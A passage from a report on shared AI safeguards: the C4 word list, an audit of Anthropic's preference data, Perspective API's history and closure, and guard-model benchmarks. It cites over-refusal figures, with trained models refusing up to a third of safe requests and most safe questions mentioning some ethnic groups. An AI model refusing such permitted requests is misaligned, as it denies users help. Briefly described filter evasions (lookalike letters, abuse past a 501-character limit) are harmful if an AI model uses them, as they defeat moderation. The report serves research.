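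Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web pages for training. They argued that hateful text often contains no rude words, and that the same word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another. A developer who follows this advice still needs another way to deal with the pornography that the list caught.

### Where the list went next

The list also affected any model trained on C4. Dodge and colleagues name Google's T5 and Switch Transformer, and *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) adds two large DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

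Other developers used the list itself. RedPajama-V2, a public collection of web text, includes a count of each page's matches with the list, so users can set their own limit. For its language model, eBay kept pages with fewer than five matches, according to *LiLiuM* (2024). *Suri* (2024), which introduces a dataset for teaching models to write long texts, allowed none. A medical article with three matches would pass eBay's filter but not Suri's. Both teams chose how strictly to filter, but they still relied on Shutterstock's choice of words.

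Switching to another list may not help much. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* combined Shutterstock's list with one of 958 words that Google had supposedly banned. The combined list had 965 different words, so the longer list contains 396 of Shutterstock's 403. The compilers may have copied from each other or from a common source.

It is unclear how many current models depend on the list. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data. It lists only three models or datasets that used word lists or similar rules: C4, Falcon and Google's Gemma. For ten others, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, it found no mention of filtering harmful text from the training data. Their developers may have used this list, a better method or no filter. Even Gemma's report mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

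Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested what the list would remove from web pages collected in August 2024. They found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each of five samples, then deleted every sentence that contained a listed word. This removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. C4's rule removes more text because it deletes the whole page.

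Pornography probably accounts for part of this gap. Pornographic actor was the occupation that filtering removed most often among Western women, across all the word lists and classifiers in the study. A developer may want to remove such text, but doing so also leaves fewer women in the training data.

The study included three classifiers, one of them Google's Perspective API. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged as hate speech, a popular profanity filter flagged only 35.8%. Different tools therefore leave different gaps in the collections they clean. Collections cleaned with the same list share many gaps, so models from separate companies could have correlated failures. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to do worse on text from and about minorities, but they didn't measure this.

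UT1, a list of web addresses, has a similar history. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that schools usually use the list to control what pupils can open, and uses it to identify adult pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) combines UT1 with its own rules and accepts that the result blocks many harmless sites, because catching harmful ones mattered more.

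The Falcon team checked the address list before using it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that they ran it on 832 million pages, of which 6 million matched, and inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches. They found fewer than 100 wrongly blocked sites, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. These sites accounted for a significant share of what the list removed, so correcting them made a large difference for little work. A similar check on C4 would probably have found the medical and legal pages.

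### Anthropic's preference data

Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless preference dataset in 2022, and Meta drew on it for Llama Guard. By late 2024, the dataset had more than 1,000 citations, and developers had trained more than 200 models on it, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an independent audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024).

For the harmless part of the dataset, about a quarter of the total, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies. The workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the dataset records the other as preferred. They had no definition of harm. Their requests ranged from violent crime to what someone would write with alphabet soup, and no label separates the serious requests from the silly ones.

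The auditors read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories. They then took a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 preferred replies in the harmless part and labelled these 4,200 or so by hand:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model wrote nonsense, repeated the question, or didn't understand it.
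- 43.7% were harmful. The model did what the user asked or expressed harmful opinions about a minority.

With a sample this large, chance could shift these shares by only a percentage point or two. Disagreement over the labels could shift them more, because the auditors labelled each conversation themselves, and only once.

A preferred reply can be harmful even when it is labelled correctly. Suppose a worker asks how to steal a car, and one reply gives exact instructions while the other gives vague ones. The worker correctly marks the exact instructions as more harmful, so the vague ones become the preferred reply. The label only compares the two replies, so a developer who takes "preferred" to mean "safe" will train a model to give vague advice on stealing cars.

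How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the data. Meta avoided the poor replies because it took only the users' opening messages. A developer who trains a chatbot to imitate the preferred replies gets all their faults. Training on comparisons between the two replies is less risky because the model learns which is better, but it can still learn that a confused answer is better than a useful one.

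### What models learned from it

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on different parts of the dataset. They chose models without extensive safety training, so that any change in refusals would come from the new data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

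The auditors trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the dataset, a second on the whole dataset, and a third on a copy that left out every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested all nine versions with XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe requests that sound dangerous.

| Share of requests refused | Helpful part only | Whole dataset | Without identity terms |
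|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsafe requests | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-2 large, safe requests | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia, unsafe requests | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| Pythia, safe requests | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT, unsafe requests | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| OPT, safe requests | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

The data worked as a safeguard. Models trained without the harmless part refused almost nothing. Adding it led them to refuse roughly half of the unsafe requests, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. A small team with no other safety data would have had to weigh those refusals of safe requests against having a model that answers nearly everything.

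Some of these refusals may be expressions of confusion. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models seem to have learned from the dataset's many unhelpful replies to apologise for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the whole dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone.

The models also refused questions about some groups more often than others. In a second test, the auditors inserted each of the 50 identity terms into the same set of questions. GPT-2 trained on the whole dataset refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "young" appear more often in the helpful part of the dataset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear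 more often in the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke the model. The models may have learned to treat the mention of some groups as a sign of danger.

The third version of each model was meant to test this explanation, and the results support it only moderately. Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe requests for GPT-2 and OPT but not for Pythia, and it lowered refusals of unsafe requests for all three. Having less training data about harm could also have lowered refusals. The models are much smaller than those in current products, which go through several kinds of safety training, so the percentages don't apply to those products.

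The auditors then reviewed 100 papers that Google Scholar ranked as influential and that cite Anthropic's work on the dataset. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare training methods or cited the work as background. A high citation count is therefore weak evidence that developers rely on the dataset as a safeguard.

According to Chehbouni and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers deliberately left harm undefined to get more varied conversations, and they presented a possible trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of their dataset. Half of the 100 papers reviewed mention this trade-off, but they usually treat it as an unavoidable consequence of making a model safe. A developer who believes that will tolerate a chatbot that refuses harmless questions about Hispanic people, even though better data might fix the problem.

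### What adapted models leave behind

Warnings can also disappear when developers adapt a model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded was Falconsai's nsfw_image_detection, a safeguard that detects explicit images. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people use it for content moderation and legal compliance, but the records don't show why people downloaded it.

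Many of the records name the model a developer started from, so the researchers could build family trees and compare each original with its adapted versions. They looked at licences, languages and model cards, the pages where developers describe what a model does and where it fails.

The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 pairs of original and adapted models. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for instance, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a model to include the agreement. When developers replaced it, they most often chose the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, neither of which contains such terms. Whether developers may do this is a legal question, but the next user will see only the new licence.

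Adapted models also listed fewer languages, and the lists shifted strongly towards English. This could reflect a loss of language coverage or more honest reporting. A developer who retrains a multilingual guard model on English forum posts may have damaged its Spanish, and should then stop listing Spanish. The records contain only what developers wrote, so they don't show how well any of these models handles a language.

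The model cards of adapted models were about half as long as those of the originals, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of adapted models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues think these cards come from the software packages used to retrain models. If so, the sparse documentation is itself the result of a default, because the package fills in a template and the developer leaves it unchanged.

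Suppose someone releases a guard model with a card warning that nobody has tested it on children's messages. A second developer retrains it on gaming slang and uploads the result with an automatically generated card that lacks the warning. A third finds this version, which seems well suited to a children's game, and has no reason to suspect a problem, even though nobody has hidden anything. OpenAI's teen policies could lose their warnings even more easily, because the advice to adapt and retest them is in a separate guide, and a developer can paste the policies into a product without it.

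Laufer and colleagues measured the length of the cards but did not check whether particular warnings survived, and a short card may link to the original. They also studied models of every kind, and people who adapt safeguards may be more careful than people who adapt other models. Someone could check whether warnings survive by listing those on the cards of the main guard models and counting how many adapted versions repeat them. Meanwhile, makers could put the most important warnings where they are copied automatically, such as in the model's files or in the message that appears when a program loads the model.

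### How much a download reveals

Adapted models account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and traced how 2,875 of the most popular models were made. Fine-tuned models, which are trained further on labelled examples, received 21% of the downloads, models with additional general training received 16%, and compressed copies received 4%. About 7% went to models that had been changed two or more times, and a warning can be lost with each change.

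Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, including LM Studio's community account, received over 22% of the downloads of models created in the last year of the study. A developer may therefore get a safeguard from a repackager without opening the original maker's page.

These figures cover all models, and neither study counts guard models separately. The best available numbers for individual guard models are on their own pages, such as the 5,595 monthly downloads of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. That count leaves out the smaller version and any repackaged copies, so it understates how many people obtained the model. It may also overstate how many use it, since one person can download a model repeatedly.

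The rules for counting downloads can greatly change the ranking. Falconsai's filter came first in the study by Laufer and colleagues, but it doesn't appear in the top ten of Longpre and colleagues, either for the whole period or for the final year. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and their rankings left out downloads of any model more than a year old, because automatic programs keep fetching old models that nobody uses. For example, one widely used software package downloads a small model from Meta whenever its tests run. The age rule removes many meaningless downloads, but it also removes those of a safeguard that has run in the same products for three years.

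Even a perfect count of downloads would not show how many products use a filter. A company that downloads a filter every day adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that saves one copy and installs it on 1,000 servers adds one. Other measures also have problems. *The ATOM Report* (2026) supplements downloads with usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Longpre and colleagues decided against that source because its selection of models and its users are too limited. People can also "like" a model on Hugging Face, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that the most liked and most downloaded models only partly overlap. One possible reason is that people download compressed copies to use but give their likes to the original.

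Download figures can show that a safeguard is available to many developers and roughly how popular it is compared with similar tools, but not what those developers used before. If 1,000 companies without any filter install the one from Falconsai, their users are probably safer. If the same companies install it to replace 1,000 different filters of similar quality, their products become more likely to fail together. The download count is the same in both cases, so someone would have to ask the companies what they used before.

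## Ten years of dependence on Google's Perspective toxicity scorer

Perspective API is a free service that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem to its readers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. Perspective runs on Google's computers, so it has no download counts, but researchers who relied on it usually said so in their papers. Those papers make it possible to follow one company's safeguard from its launch, through its years as a de facto standard, to its closure.

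### What the score meant

A developer sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute requested, such as insult, threat or profanity. The main attribute is toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

Jigsaw's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, describes the score as the probability that a reader would see the attribute in the comment. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is true of hardly any real forum. Suppose that 80% of comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic in that dataset. On a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, about 7.5% of comments with that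 score would be, so a moderator who read 0.8 as an 80% chance of toxicity would greatly overestimate it.

Jigsaw built the scorer by asking people to rate comments and training models to predict their ratings. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Jigsaw introduced in December 2021 for ten new languages. Jigsaw first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text in web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then trained the model on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English, from comments that customers had sent to Perspective. Customers could opt out of having their comments stored.

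The new model read text character by character, which helped it detect disguised insults. When Lees and colleagues replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "4" for "a", it did better than every model they compared it with. A hosted service has an advantage against such tricks because its maker sees the ones people are currently using, while the maker of a downloaded guard model sees them only if users send in examples.

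### How it became the standard

Jigsaw first offered Perspective as an aid to human moderators. Conversation AI, the research project behind it, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Newspapers used the scores to decide which comments moderators should check first. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, this allowed the *New York Times* to open three times as many articles to comments.

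Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a plugin that flagged posts for moderators and warned people before they posted something with a high Perspective score. Under its default settings, it would flag a friendly message that contained a swear word, such as one telling a friend how much the writer loved him. Forum owners could raise the threshold or choose a less sensitive score.

Hartmann and colleagues put Perspective's peak at 500 million requests a day, a figure Jigsaw announced in 2021. Jigsaw's retrospective gives almost two billion uses a day and more than 1,000 partners.

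Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for Perspective, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it to measure how toxic their language models' output was. Developers could also use it to score training data and remove text that scored too high.

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

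| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

The first author sorted the papers by hand. An AI model used as a check assigned the same category about 80% of the time, so the sorting is approximate. The table also leaves out companies that filtered their data with Perspective but never published a paper about it.

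The review gives several reasons for this success. Perspective appeared in 2017, when online harassment was prominent in the news and Germany had just passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and did not require users to prepare the text first. Google's name gave it credibility, as did its origins in a project with Wikimedia and its adoption by the *New York Times*.

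Unlike the makers of a homework assistant, researchers also need to compare their results with earlier ones. Once the main tests of toxicity used Perspective, a researcher who chose a better tool would have had no earlier results to compare with. This can keep a tool in use long after its faults are known. Hartmann and colleagues infer these motives from the history and did not survey researchers, but the need for comparable results is hard to doubt.

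### Retraining without notice

One of those tests is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a beginning and an ending. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to choose about 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. A researcher has a language model complete each beginning several times, then scores the completions with Perspective.

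Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. It had a mailing list for announcements but told users it couldn't announce every update, and users couldn't request an older version. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues took sentences that Perspective had scored in 2020 and had it score them again in February 2023. The number of sentence beginnings that counted as toxic, meaning they scored above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, although those two counts give 46%. Only 5,228 full sentences were still in the most toxic quarter.

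Many of these changes were plainly corrections. A sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, had scored 0.87 in 2020 and now scored 0.01. A sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several sentences containing obscenities that the old version had missed now scored as toxic. Forums that used Perspective got these improvements automatically.

For researchers, the same improvements made old and new results incomparable. UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had its worst-case toxicity score fall from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although Perspective was scoring exactly the same text. A new method that scored 28% after the change would look better than UDDIA if compared with the published score, but would be worse when both were scored with the same version of Perspective.

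Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the completions behind HELM, a public ranking from Stanford that then covered 37 language models. The results of 13 models changed on the ranking's main measure of toxicity, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when the share of its completions that counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a small change could move it twelve places because many models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the ranking was still a fair guide to which models did best, but the order of the rest was unreliable.

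Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and sending them to Perspective whenever a new model is added to the ranking. If the texts' scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too. Any company that depends on a hosted safeguard could use the same check to detect when the safeguard has changed.

### Wrong uses and wrong scores

A toxicity score is easy to use for something it doesn't measure. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, so a tool would score 0.33 if, for example, a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it flagged a third of all the uncivil tweets.

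This result mostly shows that toxicity and political incivility are different, since a politician can accuse opponents of hating their country without using a rude word. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion about political television, according to VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021).

Perspective also made mistakes within its intended use. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Like the models trained on Anthropic's preference data, Perspective had probably learned to treat words for certain groups as a sign of toxicity. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had added harmless sentences with such words to the training data. This didn't completely fix the problem. When Lees and colleagues tested the newer model on the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", harmless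 sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

The same score could also mean different things in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which a Hindi insult scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A German forum that used a threshold chosen for English would therefore have flagged harmless comments more often. But the alternatives could be worse. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) found Perspective more accurate than two other models on a set of Hindi tests.

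Outsiders could measure these differences but couldn't explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who had rated the comments. They also had to discover some basic limits themselves. Talas and Hutchings (2023), also cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so users could avoid detection by putting abuse after a long enough polite opening.

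Many of these problems stem from the definition of toxicity. It requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions allowed raters to label a comment toxic for either reason alone. Toxic comments don't always drive people away. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. People also disagree about what is toxic, and a single score hides that disagreement. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examines it using 17,280 participants' ratings of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

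### When the filter also grades the model

Suppose a developer uses Perspective to remove toxic text from its training data, trains a language model on the rest, and then checks the model's output with Perspective. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless conversations about gay people, the model learns less about gay people and may avoid the subject. Perspective won't flag that, since avoiding a subject isn't toxic. If Perspective misses politely worded hatred, that text stays in the training data and the model may learn to imitate it. Perspective will probably miss the imitation too.

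The final test adds little because it fails on the same inputs as the filter. The developer gets a good result in both cases and sees no sign of either mistake. The C4 word list also removed harmless pages, but a developer who used it could still discover the damage by testing the model with a different tool.

Some researchers also evaluated new toxicity detectors circularly, training them on Perspective's labels and then testing them against Perspective's scores. A detector that correctly treated "I am a gay man" as harmless would score lower on that sentence than one that copied Perspective's mistake of rating it toxic.

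Hartmann and colleagues show from published papers that developers used Perspective at each of these stages. They did not measure how much damage the circularity caused, and their counts don't show how often the same developer used Perspective both to filter a model's data and to grade the model. The danger is still clear enough to justify the simple precaution of having people, or a tool with a different origin, label a sample of the output.

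### Compared with the alternatives

Researchers who avoided Perspective would often have ended up with a worse tool. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on tweets chosen to represent a single day on Twitter. It measured average precision, which is higher when a tool ranks hateful tweets above the others, and a perfect score is 100%. Perspective averaged 44.3% and the best open-source model 41.1%. Both scores are poor, and the tools did far better on the usual academic datasets. Perspective was ahead in every language except German, although open-source models did better on tweets from Nigeria. It beat models made specifically to detect hate speech, even though it wasn't designed for that task.

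This lead did not hold on every test. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained a detector that beat Perspective on comments from Civil Comments, a former commenting platform, and released it for anyone to use. Jigsaw had published a labelled collection of about two million comments from that platform.

Jigsaw was also unusually open for a commercial provider. Its *Research* lists public datasets, code, and studies of bias in its own models. After finding that its scorer penalised statements of identity, Jigsaw published the result and ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is rare, and add that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, because nobody has comparable evidence about those. Developers who choose the safeguard with the fewest published faults may be choosing the one that outsiders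 have examined least.

### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI, "less demand for a standalone tool", and a change in Jigsaw's mission. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher limits until February 2026. It offers no direct help with moving to another service and mentions only that various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

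The explanation is plausible, because a general language model can now judge a comment by whatever rules a forum gives it. Discourse recommends that its users do this through its own AI plugin. One forum owner who had tried Gemini Flash 2.0 objected that it wasn't good enough for their community, and was told that the model was several versions out of date.

Other companies sell more direct replacements. Moderation API advertises a move in under an hour, and ExtraLenses' *Perspective API shuts down December 31, 2026* offers software that accepts the same requests but runs on the customer's own computers. These are advertisements, so they don't show what large publishers have chosen. Setting new thresholds is also harder than connecting a new tool. A forum that warned users at a Perspective score of 0.85 has to find a new threshold, because another tool may score the same comments quite differently.

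Platforms that switch to a hosted language model still depend on a provider. On 1 December 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*. A forum that tested its moderation rules on the old model now needs to test them on the new one.

The loss is greater for researchers, because nobody will be able to rescore old results once the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues therefore sent 77 datasets to Perspective between May and August 2026 and published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can compare a new toxicity detector with Perspective on those texts, but they can't use the collection to grade a new language model's output, because Perspective never scored it.

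### What a downloaded copy would have changed

Some of Perspective's faults arose because it was a hosted service, but others would have been the same if Jigsaw had let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Fault | Would downloaded weights have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Changes without notice | Yes, because a saved copy stays the same |
| Closure by the owner | Yes, because users could keep running their copies |
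| Errors about identity and dialect | No, although users could retrain the model |
| Unexplained bias | Only partly, because weights don't reveal who rated the comments |
| A contested definition of toxicity | No |
| Use for incivility or hate speech | No |
| The same tool filtering data and grading models | No |

One drawback of downloading is that copies go out of date. If everyone had saved a copy in 2020, the Indonesian football club would still score 0.87 wherever nobody had installed an update. Researchers need a version that never changes, while forums need one that keeps up with new slang and insults. A hosted service could meet both needs by keeping old versions available under fixed names and letting each customer decide when to switch. That would have solved the problem of silent retraining, but users would still have needed the weights to keep using the scorer after the service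 closed.

### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would control themselves. The main ones are:

- a permanent version number for every release, so that others can repeat a measurement
- a clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid
- separate test results for each language
- room for context, such as who is speaking and to whom
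- scores that show how far people agree, instead of how confident the model is
- open weights, training data and instructions to raters
- independence from any one company and from the models that the tool grades
- money from several sources, so that no single funder can end the project by leaving

The first two would have prevented much of the trouble with little effort. Version numbers would have let researchers see when their scores were no longer comparable, and a clear statement of scope would at least have warned those who used a toxicity score to measure political incivility. According to the review, no available classifier meets both requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so reflects the same idea of toxicity. Guard models that take a policy prompt let developers write their own definition, but developers rarely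 give their prompts version numbers.

Other requirements are harder to meet. To judge context, a tool needs information about the speaker, the target and their earlier conversation, which means collecting more personal data about people who may already be victims of abuse. Long-term funding is also uncertain, as it was for OpenSSL, and the review includes no estimate of what a successor would cost.

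A company that loses interest in a shared tool can hand it over to someone else, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and its instructions to raters, and expect that doing so would cost very little. Researchers could then keep scoring new text with the old models and look for the causes of the biases they have measured.

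## Experiments: how shared guard models perform and what they have in common

Forums that have to replace Perspective can choose among dozens of free guard models. Researchers have published many comparisons of these models, and the results often conflict. They have done much less research on whether one guard model catches what another misses, which a developer needs to know before paying to run two.

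### Fourteen guard models on the same samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 free guard models on 79,331 samples of English text. Qwen Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 84% of the unsafe samples, more than any other model. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 33%, and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. Across all 14 models, size had almost no relation to the share of unsafe samples caught.

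A confusion table shows both kinds of mistake. For every 1,000 samples in the test, Qwen Guard did roughly this:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe (547) | 459 | 88 |
| Labelled safe (453) | 209 | 244 |

Recall is the share of unsafe samples that a model flags, here 459 of 547, or 84%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are unsafe, here 459 of 668, or 69%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe samples that it flags, here 209 of 453, or 46%. A model that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall means little on its own.

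Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. But a homework assistant that blocked nearly half of the harmless questions in a difficult area would lose its users. For the other 13 models, the paper's chart shows more false alarms than its precision figures imply, so only the recall figures are safe to compare.

As with Perspective's scores, flags are less reliable where harmful messages are rare. On a forum where 2% of messages are harmful, fewer than 4% of Qwen Guard's flags would be correct at these rates. The share would probably be higher on a real forum, because many of the safe samples in this test were borderline.

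Qwen Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial, and it ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model would have come tenth, with 47% recall and 89% precision. A developer who installs Qwen Guard has to make the same decision, and it matters more than the choice between several of the lower-ranked models.

The labels are a bigger problem. About 85% of the samples, including every safe one, came from RealToxicityPrompts, and Harsh and colleagues labeled a sample unsafe if Perspective had scored it above 0.5 for toxicity or a similar attribute. A guard model that judged the Indonesian football club correctly would have been marked wrong wherever Perspective's old score was wrong. The leading models kept their order when the researchers moved the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, but the labels still depended on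 Perspective's scores.

This helps explain Llama Guard's low score. It caught 81% of the violent samples but only 12% of those with profanity. The MLCommons list behind its categories has no entry for profanity, so many of these misses were consistent with its own rules. That explanation works less well for gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 64% of the violent samples.

But gpt-oss-safeguard did much better in *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same size of the model on eight sets of chatbot replies. It was right 82% of the time on average. The plain gpt-oss-20b model, given a simple instruction to judge the reply, was right 83% of the time, so a small team may gain little from the specialised version.

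Part of the difference may come from the policy prompts that testers give gpt-oss-safeguard. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, used a policy prompt that the testers wrote themselves, so the model's score also depends on their wording.

The same guard model can even be too lenient in one test and too strict in another. Google's ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the 14 models but missed more than half of the unsafe samples. In *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guard models on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, false alarms were a far bigger problem for the ShieldGemma models than misses. A developer who chose ShieldGemma because it was lenient in one test could find it too strict in use.

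### Specialist fields

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the guard model called PolyGuard, compared 19 guard models across eight fields, including finance, law and education. The researchers collected more than 150 real policies, from company conduct rules to the EU's AI Act, and extracted over 1,000 rules. For each rule, a language model without safety training wrote messages that broke it. A model then rewrote them as harmless messages on the same topic.

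The table gives the recall of four of the guard models in percent.

| Guard model | Social media messages | Finance | Education | Computer code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55 | 61 | 23 | 29 | 76 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85 | 77 | 65 | 50 | 86 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82 | 86 | 84 | 55 | 90 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

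Education here includes cheating, biased teaching material and pupils' privacy. The makers of a homework assistant would do far better with IBM's model than with Meta's, which they couldn't have guessed from the companies' reputations. Microsoft's service looks useless here because Microsoft built it to detect hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, not insider trading, and any company that installs it as general protection has misunderstood what it does.

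Newer versions were not always better. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, recall rose from 36% to 55% on social media messages but fell from 60% to 3% on messages that broke European data protection rules. A developer who updates a guard model automatically could lose protection in one field while gaining it in another, so an update needs the same tests as a new model.

AI models wrote all the messages in this benchmark, and real users may phrase things differently. The safe messages were also deliberately similar to the unsafe ones. Even so, scores vary so much between fields that a single average is a poor guide for any specialist product.

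### Other languages and changed rules

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on requests for articles that spread false claims. They translated the requests into eight languages and inserted names from 195 countries, which gave 669,280 prompts. Because the requests were the same in each language, differences in the results came from the language.

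Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the English prompts and only 9.1% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. But it flagged 50.3% in Urdu and 42.2% in Nepali, so English speakers didn't always get the best protection. The two earlier versions flagged about 10% or less in every language. Khan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a new category for defamation. But a request to write that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration still fits none of the categories, because it doesn't defame anyone.

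Adding translated examples to a guard model's training data can create new errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a family of small guard models, describes an early version that learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger because only the harmful training examples had been translated. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by translating harmless examples too. Checking the translations was difficult in some languages. In a trial with Amharic, an AI checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate.

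A guard model with fixed categories also has trouble when the rules change. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but forbid diagnoses. Their system, CourtGuard, looks up relevant passages in a policy document. One AI agent argues that a text breaks the policy, another defends it, and a third decides. When the researchers replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, the system sorted 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. This is a small test on a fairly clear-cut subject, but it supports the case for giving guard models their rules at the time of use. The debate requires several model calls per text, which would be impractical for many live products.

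### When the label is wrong

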